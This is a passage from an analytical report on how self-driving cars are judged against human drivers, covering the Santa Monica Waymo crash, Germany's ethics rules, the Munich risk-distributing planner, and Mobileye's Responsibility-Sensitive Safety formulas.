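Six workshops can't show how common these views are in the population. The participants trusted independent certification and data on real-world outcomes most, so they didn't reject statistics as evidence. They distrusted information that came directly from manufacturers.

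### The UN's newer regulation

In June 2026 a UN forum approved a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including those in cars without a steering wheel, but it isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on July 30 that the draft, provisionally Regulation 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the underlying treaty's 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object within six months. That many objections seem unlikely, since CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the parties that voted in June were unanimous. An official told AFP, the outlet's source, that the regulation should take effect in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China belong to a separate treaty, to which the forum added the same rules.

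The draft quoted in the UK consultation sets out, as a general concept, that self-driving systems must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) likewise reports that the cars must match or exceed a competent human driver.

The new regulation relies less than Regulation 157 on fixed tests with a pass mark. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces the forum's session reports, it puts more weight on the manufacturer's safety management, its structured argument that the car is safe, and monitoring once the car is on the road. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let each manufacturer explain how it defines the careful driver, using a driver model, a list of behaviours or both.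 No approach would be preferred.

This avoids writing another flawed model into law. It also lets manufacturers choose a human driver whom their car can easily beat, so the standard will depend heavily on whether approval authorities can recognise a weak comparison.

### NIEON and the reasonable driver test

Waymo's collision avoidance tests use a model of a sober, watchful driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Unlike model 1, NIEON has no fixed reaction time. Its reaction time is measured from the moment another road user stops behaving as a driver would expect, and it is shorter when the signs of danger build up quickly. According to the UK consultation paper, such an ideal driver may resemble a careful and competent one under some definitions.

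NIEON is useful before a release because engineers can run it through thousands of simulated conflicts and compare its responses with their software's. But it estimates only how an attentive person would respond once a conflict has begun, not whether a careful person would have got into it.

Koopman and Widen propose a broader test, applied to each crash individually. If a reasonably careful human driver would have avoided the harm, they would treat the computer as a negligent driver and hold the manufacturer responsible. The injured person wouldn't have to find the fault in the software. As in an ordinary negligence case, a court could consider everything the car did, including its speed before anyone was in danger.

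The drawback of this breadth is that the test contains no numbers, so two juries could disagree about the same crash, and an engineer can't run the test in a simulator. Juries also apply it only after the harm has happened, although a company can try to predict their verdicts. NIEON gives repeatable results but covers only part of the question that the reasonable driver test addresses.

### The Santa Monica crash

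The difference mattered on January 23, 2026, when a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 8:30 a.m. the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving away empty at 17 mph. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and ran into the road between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but struck her with its front right corner. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

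Waymo said its car detected the child immediately and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

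Waymo described the model behind this estimate as peer-reviewed, but the estimate itself can't have been, since the company published it five days after the crash. Still, the estimate seems plausible. If the car and the person brake equally hard on a dry road, the difference between 6 and 14 mph corresponds to the person starting to brake about 0.3 seconds later, and a computer could well react that much sooner than an attentive driver.

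Waymo's comparison does not show whether 17 mph was a suitable speed. The human driver in the comparison appears to start at the same speed as the car, so a car that approaches too fast is compared with a person who also approaches too fast.

Driving slightly slower would have made a large difference. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253, or about 15.9². With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at 15.9 mph or less would have stopped before reaching the point of impact. The calculation is rough because the speeds are rounded and a slower car would have met the girl at a slightly different moment. But it suggests that driving at 15 mph would have prevented the collision, whereas reacting faster than a human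 only made it less severe.

The Waymo was well below the 25 mph speed limit where the crash happened, but about 40 feet earlier it had left a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. The distance doesn't prove this, because a car can gently accelerate from 15 to 17 mph in about 30 feet. If the car's data show that it exceeded 15 mph inside the zone, it broke a simple rule. Otherwise it drove legally, and the question is whether it was careful enough.

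There are good reasons to think a careful driver would have gone more slowly. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. These signs of danger continued past the point where the speed limit changed. Driving 500 feet at 15 mph instead of 17 takes less than three seconds longer, so even someone who only wanted to minimise total harm and delay would probably have slowed down. However, 17 mph is already cautious compared with most traffic, and many attentive parents probably drive past schools at that speed.

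NHTSA opened its investigation on January 28 to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", including whether it obeyed the posted limits. The investigation therefore covers the car's approach as well as its reaction. The NTSB is looking for the probable cause of the crash, and all aspects were still under investigation when it released its preliminary account on March 3.

UN Regulation 157 and the UK draft also cover what a car does before a situation becomes critical. The UN regulation requires anticipatory behaviour that reduces risk, although its two driver models apply only once another vehicle is in conflict with the car. Under the UK draft's principles, cars should predict potential hazards and keep safe margins, so it would be hard to call a car careful and competent for its braking alone.

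### A car that fails where any human would succeed

In Santa Monica, the car probably reacted better than a human would have, but it may have been worse at anticipating. Comparing a car with a human driver becomes harder when the car is far safer overall but sometimes fails at something any sober adult could do.

Suppose that human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance and a self-driving fleet has 10 over the same distance. If any attentive person would have avoided all 10, the fleet is negligent every time under the reasonable driver test. The test applies only to crashes that happened, so it leaves out the 100 that human drivers would have had. Each finding of negligence can be correct, but a regulator who banned the fleet on that basis would cause 90 more serious crashes.

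Failures at easy tasks matter even when the crash total is low, because people on the road rely on drivers to manage the basics. A road worker turns their back on traffic because even a mediocre driver will see a line of cones, and a pedestrian steps onto a crossing after making eye contact with a driver who has stopped. If cars can fail at such things without warning, everyone else has to be more careful, and crash counts don't include that burden. One easy failure is also a reason to suspect others. A good human driver who misses a stop sign was probably inattentive for a moment, but software that misses one may have a fault in how it interprets the situation, which could cause the same failure wherever something similar appears.

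Under UN Regulation 157, a system breaches its duty if it has a foreseeable and preventable crash, however many others it has avoided. The UK draft is more flexible. In November 2026, Waymo's cars could not reliably stay stopped for police hand signals, which would count against them under principle 8, on emergency services. But the transport secretary need only have "particular regard" to the principles, and could in theory authorise a car that falls short on one of them.

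The careful human driver can also be too low a standard. Suppose the Waymo in Santa Monica had been able to slow to 6 mph but, because of a fault, had braked only as early as an attentive human and hit the girl at 14 mph. Judged only against a careful person, its braking would have been acceptable. It would have failed Regulation 157, which requires a system to avoid any collision that it safely can. This requirement is stricter than the standard for any human driver, and reasonably so, because a manufacturer can repair a car that reacts more slowly than it should, whereas a person can't choose to react 0.3 seconds faster.

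## Germany's ethics rules and a planner that limits each person's risk

Comparing a self-driving car with a careful driver gives little guidance once a crash is unavoidable, because human drivers then mostly act on instinct. Software has time to compare its options, so its makers have to decide beforehand how it will treat the people in danger. In 2016 a commission appointed by Germany's transport minister began working out rules for this. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen.

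The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty rules. They require self-driving cars to reduce harm overall, and they limit what a car may do to any one person.

### What the Commission decided

Under Rule 2, a government may license automated driving only if it is expected to have a positive risk balance compared with human driving. If it does, Rule 3 holds that the unavoidable risks that remain are no reason to keep the cars off the road. Under Rule 6, introducing the technology may even be a moral duty if it could prevent a good deal of harm.

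Other rules protect individuals. Cars should drive defensively enough that emergencies seldom arise. In an emergency, human life comes before property and animals. The Commission had doubts about a general ranking, because an oil spill from a road tanker or a citywide power failure could later hurt people. It kept the simple rule because software can apply it and it should prevent the most harm in most cases.

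Rule 9 covers crashes in which someone is bound to get hurt:

- The car may not choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another, for example by sacrificing one person to save several.
- General programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

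The ban on offsetting follows a 2006 judgment of Germany's Constitutional Court. The court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, reasoning that killing innocent people to save others would treat them as mere instruments. The Commission accepts that a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily to blame. A court reaches that verdict afterwards, from the details of a single emergency, and the Commission doubts that a programmer could turn such verdicts into a general instruction.

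A ban on offsetting victims seems at first to conflict with permission to reduce their number, because a program that always chooses the fewest injuries will sometimes injure one person to spare several.

### What the 2021 law took over

*The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes Germany's 2021 law as the first national framework for cars that need no driver within defined conditions. It also identifies areas that still need to be settled through later laws, ethical conventions or company decisions.

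The law requires every such car to have a system that avoids accidents and reduces damage. If an accident is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority and may not weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age or sex (Library of Congress, 2021). Both requirements are also in the Commission's rules.

Germany's autonomous driving law doesn't expressly include the ban on offsetting lives. According to *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the law doesn't explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments of human lives, so a manufacturer could argue that its software is allowed to choose one death over five. The 2006 judgment doesn't clearly settle the matter, because it concerned killing by the state, not by a private company such as a carmaker.

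The law also requires a car to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stopped or otherwise stable state, if it could continue its trip only by breaking traffic law.

### Justifying a risk before anyone knows the victim

The Commission reconciles its rules by looking at when the decision is made. When engineers write the software, nobody knows whom it will injure. If the program lowers every road user's risk "in equal measure", it is then in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later kills. The Commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. The passengers of a hijacked plane, however, are already known when someone decides to shoot the plane down, and nobody could tell them that the decision is good for them.

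Philosophers call these the ex ante and ex post points of view. T. M. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and his followers disagree about which point of view matters. On the ex ante view, people can object only to their own chance of harm, so a small risk in return for a larger benefit is acceptable. On the ex post view, a policy that is almost certain to kill someone must be justifiable to that person, even if nobody yet knows who it will be. Applied strictly, the ex post view makes even ordinary driving hard to defend, because driving kills some people for the convenience of others. The Commission therefore had good reason to start from the ex ante view.

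But the ex ante argument also supports programming a car to swerve and kill one other person when it would otherwise kill five, a conclusion the Commission explicitly refuses to draw. If everyone is equally likely to be any of the six, a program that swerves lowers each person's chance of dying in such an emergency from five in six to one in six, so it reduces everyone's risk in equal measure.

The ban therefore needs a separate reason. One possible reason is that a general program still acts at particular moments. When the car swerves, its sensors have already detected the person it will hit, who was safe until then. A policy can be in everyone's interest when engineers adopt it and still lead to an act that nobody could justify to the person the car hits.

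On this reading, the rules are consistent. Engineers may reduce the number of victims through speed, following distance and braking, but they may not redirect danger towards someone who was safe. Koopman and Widen's rule against hitting anyone who wasn't already in the car's path sets the same limit. The Commission couldn't reach a consensus on cases where several people are already in immediate danger, though it thought it reasonable to demand the course that kills the fewest.

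In the example, obeying the ban means four more deaths. Such emergencies are probably much rarer than those where earlier braking helps, so the ban should have little effect on total deaths.

### When one group's risk rises

The condition "in equal measure" matters more often, because almost any design helps some groups more than others. In the invented region described earlier, human drivers kill 20 pedestrians and 80 other people a year. Design A would kill 25 pedestrians and 5 others, and design B would kill 12 pedestrians and 28 others.

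Design A has a positive balance of risks, so it meets the licensing condition in Rule 2. But it raises the risk to pedestrians, so the ex ante argument fails for people who walk everywhere. They are like patients with a known allergy to a vaccine, whom doctors usually exempt because the vaccine is likely to harm them.

Read literally, though, the Commission's condition also excludes design B, because B lowers pedestrian deaths by 40% but other deaths by 65%. Engineers could make the reductions equal by letting other deaths rise from 28 to 48, but that would make no pedestrian safer. The Commission can hardly have meant to require this. Its condition makes more sense as a requirement that nobody's risk should rise, which rules out shifting risk from one person to another but allows some people to benefit more than others.

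Philosophers would also disagree about design A. John Rawls asked which rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. If they assumed they had an equal chance of being anyone in the region, they would choose A, but Rawls thought they would choose the arrangement that is best for whoever does worst under it. His view favours B if people who mostly walk face the highest risk. The German rules also lean towards B, because Rule 2 puts the protection of individuals ahead of "all other utilitarian considerations" and Rule 5 calls for as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

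### How the Munich planner weighs risks

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich turned several such principles into a working planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023). They wanted to distribute risk fairly because carmakers have a commercial incentive to protect their own passengers first.

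For every path it considers, the planner estimates the risk to each road user nearby. Risk *R* is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts other people's movements, and the planner uses these predictions to calculate the probability of a collision. It estimates harm as the probability of a serious injury, using US crash data. This estimate depends on the angle of impact, the change in speed and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but not on age or sex.

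A collision changes the lighter party's speed more. If a two-tonne car hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.6 m/s and the car's by 0.4 m/s.

The planner then sets aside every path whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level. This limit is a hard constraint as long as at least one path stays below it. If none does, the planner compares all the paths on risk alone.

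Among the acceptable paths, the planner picks the one with the lowest total cost for risk, delay and discomfort. The cost for risk is

*J = w₁T + w₂E + w₃M − w₁D*,

where *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* are weights and the terms are as follows:

| Term | Calculation for each path | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *T*, total risk | Sum of everyone's *R*, divided by the number of road users | Least risk overall |
| *E*, inequality | Average difference in *R* over all pairs of road users | Equal treatment |
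| *M*, worst harm | Largest *H* for anyone, raised to a power of at least 1 | Priority for the worst off |
| *D*, responsibility | Sum of *r* × *R*, where *r* is each person's responsibility, from 0 to just under 1 | Less weight on risks to people who cause danger |

Road users count as more responsible if they break traffic rules, drive a heavy vehicle or have more control over the outcome, such as a driver following another car. Because *r* stays below 1, the planner should never ignore anyone's risk completely. But the printed formula for *D* doesn't divide by the number of road users, although the formula for *T* does. Taken literally, the formula for *D* could reward the car for endangering a responsible person in busy traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues intend the opposite, so the omission is presumably a mistake.

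A more serious problem is that the equality term can make the planner prefer a path that is worse for one person and better for nobody, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose one path exposes two people to risks of 5 and 1 in a million, and another exposes both to 5 in a million. With equal weights, the terms for total risk (averaged over the two people) and inequality (the difference between their risks) add up to 3 + 4 = 7 for the first path and 5 + 0 = 5 for the second, so on these two terms the planner prefers the second. This can happen whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk.

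### What the ethical terms cost

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios in cities, on country roads and on motorways. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were built by hand to be dangerous. The team compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility term because the other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

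To compare the planners, the team looked at the 100 highest risks in each group of road users. Under the ethical planner, the car itself faced about the same risks as under the selfish planner, but other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower ones. In the accidents that happened in the simulation, though, the two planners caused similar harm to other road users as a whole. The team attributes this difference to inexact risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

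Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives exact figures for a later version of the planner. Its weights, based on a survey, were 53% for total risk, 12% for equality and 35% for the worst harm. The table shows the total harm across all simulated accidents, with the figures for people in other vehicles calculated by subtraction. Harm is measured as the probability of serious injury, so a total of 15 means roughly 15 serious injuries.

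| Planner | Own car | Other vehicles | Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three combined | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

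The combined planner caused 0.31 (2%) more harm overall than the planner that minimised total risk, but 0.08 less harm to vulnerable people. Both differences are smaller than the harm from a single severe accident, so a different set of scenarios could easily reverse them.

The combined planner reduced harm to vulnerable people by 56% compared with the selfish planner. Minimising total risk, with no term for equality or the worst off, achieved 96% of that reduction, so nearly all the protection came from including other people's risk in the calculation.

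The planner that used only the equality term protected vulnerable people best, with 0.69 less harm to them than minimising total risk, but total harm rose by 5.34. At the low weight the survey gave it, the equality term added much less harm.

Geisslinger concludes that the combined planner shifts harm from vulnerable people to its own car. However, more of the harm shifts to people in other vehicles. Compared with the selfish planner, harm rose by 0.51 in the planner's own car and by 1.07 in other vehicles. People in those vehicles could complain of a risk transfer if the selfish planner were the starting point, but not if the standard planner were, because every group is safer under the combined planner than under the standard one.

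The limit on acceptable risk had a larger effect than the fairness terms. When Geisslinger added a limit of one in 100,000 to the combined planner, total harm in the simulation fell by 21%, from 15.21 to 12.00, presumably because the limit stopped the planner from accepting danger to save time. In one scenario, a stricter limit kept the car behind a slow scooter when it would otherwise have overtaken into oncoming traffic.

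A tighter limit isn't always safer, since total harm rose again to 12.73 when the limit was one in a million. Geisslinger suggests that the simulated traffic, which never brakes, hit cars that slowed down or stopped. Real drivers would usually react, so the best limit on a real road could be quite different. The scenarios are also far more dangerous than normal driving, and nobody had run the planner on a real car when Geisslinger wrote the thesis.

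### Whether the planner obeys the German rules

Geisslinger says the planner complies with the ban on offsetting because it works with probabilities before anyone knows who will get hurt. Geisslinger also cites the Commission's condition that programming should reduce everyone's risk to the same extent, but the planner didn't literally do this in the simulation. Compared with the standard planner, it reduced harm by 23% in its own car, 51% in other vehicles and 81% among vulnerable people. It meets the weaker condition that no group should be worse off, though the Commission's comparison is with human drivers, whom the simulation didn't include.

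The planner works less well in an emergency where the car can't avoid hitting someone. Suppose that two pedestrians each face a risk of 0.72 if the car goes straight on, and one bystander faces the same risk if it swerves. Counting only these three people, the worst possible harm is the same either way, and so is the average difference in risk, at 0.48. The planner then compares total risk, which averages 0.48 per person for going straight on and 0.24 for swerving, so it steers the car toward the bystander.

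A manufacturer could add a hard constraint against paths that endanger someone who was previously safe, which the Munich planner lacks. In an earlier paper, Geisslinger et al. argue that a self-driving car, unlike a runaway trolley, has no initial setting and actively calculates every path. That makes it harder to say which outcome the car merely allows. But at any moment some people are in the way of a moving car and others aren't, so engineers could still program the car to distinguish between them.

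The planner does better on another legal requirement. According to Geisslinger, EU rules of August 2022 prohibit giving the protection of people inside a fully automated car priority over the protection of people outside it. The three terms in the combined planner apply in the same way to both groups.

### Whose view of risk, and whose weights

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner in the same journal. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises the objection that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

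Rawls wanted to improve the prospects of the worst-off members of society, but the Munich term is based on the worst injury a manoeuvre could cause, however unlikely. A planner using it can therefore accept a high chance of a severe crash to avoid a remote chance of a slightly worse one. In the simulations, a planner using only this term, which is meant to protect the worst off, caused 50% more harm to vulnerable people than the selfish planner did. The principles also conflicted, and in some scenarios the paths they favoured were more than ten metres apart after two seconds.

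A weighted sum can settle such conflicts, but then the weights determine who faces more danger. Geisslinger's weights came from 247 people who answered nine questions online. About four fifths were men, most of them in their twenties, and Germans were heavily overrepresented. Geisslinger acknowledges this bias and points out that an average of their answers is a compromise rather than a consensus. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book in which Paulo and Kirchmair argue that the public has to make such decisions.

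Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that the Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's own point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may detect that it has enough room, but the other driver can't see it and could move into its path. They also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. This seems mistaken, because the Munich harm estimate depends on mass and on whether a person is inside a vehicle.

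The researchers tested their idea by running their own planner in 683 simulated scenarios. When the planner gave equal weight to the car's view and other road users' views, the risk to the car was 7.5% to 8.7% higher than when it used the car's view alone, and the risk to each of the others was 8.4% to 22.3% lower. Using only the others' views gave the worst result overall, because it put the car in much more danger. The researchers had to choose by hand how uncertain other people were about the car's movements, so the result shows that the point of view can matter, but not how much it would change the Munich planner.

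Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich approach to risk in a planner that learns by trial and error. They report that it created less risk than the methods they compared it with and drove no worse. But their safety constraint limits the expected total risk over time, so many quiet moments can offset a very dangerous one. The Munich ceiling on risk prevents this as long as an acceptable path exists.

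The responsibility term is the least tested part of the Munich planner. It could discourage people from stepping in front of cars they expect to stop, but it also gives less protection to anyone the software classifies as at fault. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that software can't easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life. Geisslinger also warns in the thesis that a car relying on responsibility alone might prioritize avoiding blame over preventing accidents.

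## Mobileye's formal rules for not causing a crash

The Munich planner compares risks, so its safety depends on how well it estimates probabilities. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, wanted rules that engineers could prove safe. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed hard constraints that they named Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

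The constraints say how far a car must stay from other road users and what it must do when it gets too close. The planner can choose the most comfortable or efficient path that meets the constraints. Mobileye promises that such a car will never cause a crash, but not that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others can't stop them from driving into it.

### Why Mobileye rejected proof by mileage

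Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the claim that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours. They think society will accept machines only if the rate is a thousand times lower, or one per billion hours. They took this target from air bags and aviation. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would take 144 years to drive that far.

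A short lemma shows that even this wouldn't be enough. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, where *p* is below 0.1 and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through 1/*p* trials without failing is

(1 − *p*)^(1/*p*) ≥ *e*^(−2) ≈ 0.135.

A car that fails once in a billion hours therefore has at least a 13.5% chance of driving a billion hours without a failure, in which case the test couldn't distinguish it from a car that never fails. For rare failures the chance is about 37%, but the lemma uses a looser bound that is easy to prove.

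The lemma shows only that 1/*p* trials are too few. About 3/*p* trials without a failure are enough for 95% confidence, by the formula behind Kalra and Paddock's estimate. The target of one in a billion makes mileage hopeless as a test. Waymo has already driven enough miles to give a clear answer to the more modest question of whether a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do.

The assumed fatality rate for human drivers is also too high. One fatal accident per million hours at 30 mph is 3.3 per 100 million miles, about three times the US figure of 1.09 deaths that Kalra and Paddock used. It is closer to the 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in the IIHS data for urban roads other than freeways. With the 1.09 figure, it takes more miles to show that a car matches human drivers, which helps Mobileye's argument. But the target would then be about 330 times as safe as a human driver,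 not 1,000 times.

Mobileye also argues that changing a single line of the planner's code makes the miles already driven worthless as proof of safety, since the change might have introduced a new failure. That goes too far, because most changes leave most of a car's behaviour the same. But the worry is reasonable, since Waymo's school bus fault came from one software release in a fleet with an excellent record. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't think simulation solves the problem either, because a simulator might predict one planner's crash rate almost perfectly and still fail to show that an odd manoeuvre by the next planner confuses human drivers.

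### Five rules and a required response

RSS is an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

| Rule | What it means in the model |
|---|---|
| Don't hit the car in front | Keep a safe following distance |
| Don't cut in recklessly | Leave other drivers enough room to respond |
| Don't insist on the right of way | Even with a green light, brake for a car that is stuck in the junction |
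| Be careful where you can't see | Allow for hidden road users who move at any reasonable speed |
| Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another | Brake or steer to make up for other people's mistakes |

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when two road users are too close both lengthways and sideways. Two cars in neighbouring lanes can drive side by side because the sideways distance between them is safe. When a situation becomes dangerous, RSS requires a "proper response", which depends on which of the two distances was safe until then. A car that drifts towards its neighbour has to stop moving sideways. A car that gets too close to the one in front has to brake at a set minimum rate, after a short response time, until the gap is safe again.

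The car works out its response to each road user separately and then obeys the strictest limit. This takes little computation, but it works only if the limits never contradict each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore avoided rules that could conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for one road user and brake for another.

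### The safe following distance

The safe gap depends on the speed of the rear car, *v*, and of the front car, *u*. It also depends on four parameters: the rear car's response time *ρ*, its greatest acceleration *a* during that time, the braking *b* that it can count on afterwards, and the hardest braking *B* that it expects from the front car. The gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*),

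or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes one second to respond and might be accelerating at 2 m/s² during that second. It then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *vρ* | What the rear car covers at its current speed before it responds | 20 m |
| ½*aρ*² | The extra distance if it is accelerating | 1 m |
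| (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) | Its braking distance, from 22 m/s | 60.5 m |
| *u*² / (2*B*) | The front car's braking distance, which counts in its favour | −25 m |
| *d* | Safe gap | 56.5 m |

The proof that this gap is enough is based on the worst case. If the front car can brake harder than the rear car, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so a gap that is safe at those two moments is safe throughout. The rest follows by induction, because a rear car that starts with a safe gap and responds properly whenever the gap becomes unsafe will reach the next safe moment without a collision.

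Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that the rules are useful in practice because the car only has to check a condition on present positions and speeds, and doesn't have to predict what other drivers will do. As long as the condition holds, the car has a safe way to stop.

### Choosing the parameters

The proof holds for any values under which the front car can brake harder than the rear car, but the choice of values greatly affects traffic. The table changes one value from the example at a time. The last column assumes that every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the safe gap.

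| Assumption | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1,740 |
| Rear car responds in 0.3 seconds | 34.1 m | 1,840 |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 1,080 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 81.5 m | 830 |

If the safe following distance is calculated with the rear car braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the car can follow 20 metres closer and the lane can carry almost 50% more cars. But the car will fail to brake that hard more often, for example when the road is wet or its tyres are worn, and then the proof that it won't cause a crash no longer holds. Someone has to decide how often that may happen in return for smoother traffic.

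Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming that the car in front can brake harder covers more real emergencies but makes the self-driving car more defensive. If the assumed braking is infinite, the self-driving car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. The researchers want regulators to set reasonable values.

RSS therefore still requires weighing safety against usefulness, but a regulator does this once and in public, instead of the planner doing it many times a second. This is an advantage because outsiders can see and criticise a braking limit far more easily than the weights inside a planner. But to choose the limit sensibly, the regulator needs to know how often drivers brake harder than that and how bad the resulting crashes are, which it can learn only from real driving data.

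### What the proofs cover

A car following RSS is guaranteed not to cause a crash as long as other road users stay within the assumed limits, the car can brake as hard as assumed, and its sensors capture the scene correctly. If everyone follows the rules, there are no crashes.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked part of this with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about moving machines. They proved that two cars in one lane won't collide, whether they drive in the same direction or towards each other. The proof covers every controller that stays within the RSS limits, so engineers don't have to repeat it for each design. Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the safe distance is the shortest possible, since the worst case ends in a collision if the gap is any smaller.

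They left sideways movement for future work. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can drift left and then right without stopping, so the same proof doesn't work for sideways movement. The original paper does have a pen-and-paper proof for it.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that even for following another car, the formula can give too short a gap when the rear car has better brakes than the front car. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4 m/s², with the other values as before. The formula gives a safe gap of only 1.25 metres, since the rear car needs much less distance to stop. But the rear car closes three metres on the front car before it starts to brake and another 4.5 metres before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of 7.5 metres.

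Koopman and colleagues published a corrected formula for the case where the rear car has the stronger brakes. Both the original proof and the computer-checked one assume the opposite, so neither covers this case. It matters when a car tries to save space by adjusting its gap to the vehicle ahead, which might be a heavy lorry.

Engineers can also use RSS to supervise a planner that is too complex to verify. A simple checker watches the planner's commands and switches to a proven response before the car leaves the safe region. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) develops a logic for proving that such arrangements are safe, including ones with several fallbacks. It applies the logic to the case of a car that has to pull over.

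RSS was running in Mobileye's test fleet by 2019, according to Koopman and colleagues, and Strauss and Mitsch described it in 2023 as the basis of the company's self-driving car. *ScenePilot* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous test scenarios, still calls it widely adopted. None of this shows how many crashes RSS prevents on real roads, and nobody outside Mobileye can calculate a crash rate for its cars without mileage figures like those Waymo publishes.

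### The IEEE 2846 standard

RSS visibly influenced IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineers' association IEEE published in April 2022. Jack Weast of Intel, then Mobileye's owner, helped write a revision of the RSS paper and chaired the standard's working group for more than two years. In a June 2022 status report, IEEE (2022) listed Francesca Favaro of Waymo as acting chair and Kevin Gay of Uber as secretary, so the group wasn't just promoting Mobileye's ideas.

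The standard lists the minimum assumptions a developer must make about other road users in common situations. For example, when a car follows another, its developer must assume some limit on how hard the vehicle in front will brake. In a presentation of the draft, IEEE (2022) listed features shared by the safety models it had studied. Several of these, such as a definition of a hazardous situation and a set of proper responses, come directly from RSS or closely resemble parts of it.

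But the draft gave these limits as symbols without numbers, and set no pass mark for any scenario. The presentation mentioned a German rule under which a developer may assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the worked example, that assumption adds five metres to the gap.

Developers have to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the draft defined as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". How often a behaviour occurs therefore matters here too, and the data leave a lot of room for choice. In the studies the working group reviewed, pedestrians at one type of crossing averaged 1.5 m/s, while jaywalkers at intersections reached 4.6 m/s, so a car designed for the average speed will not allow for a running child.

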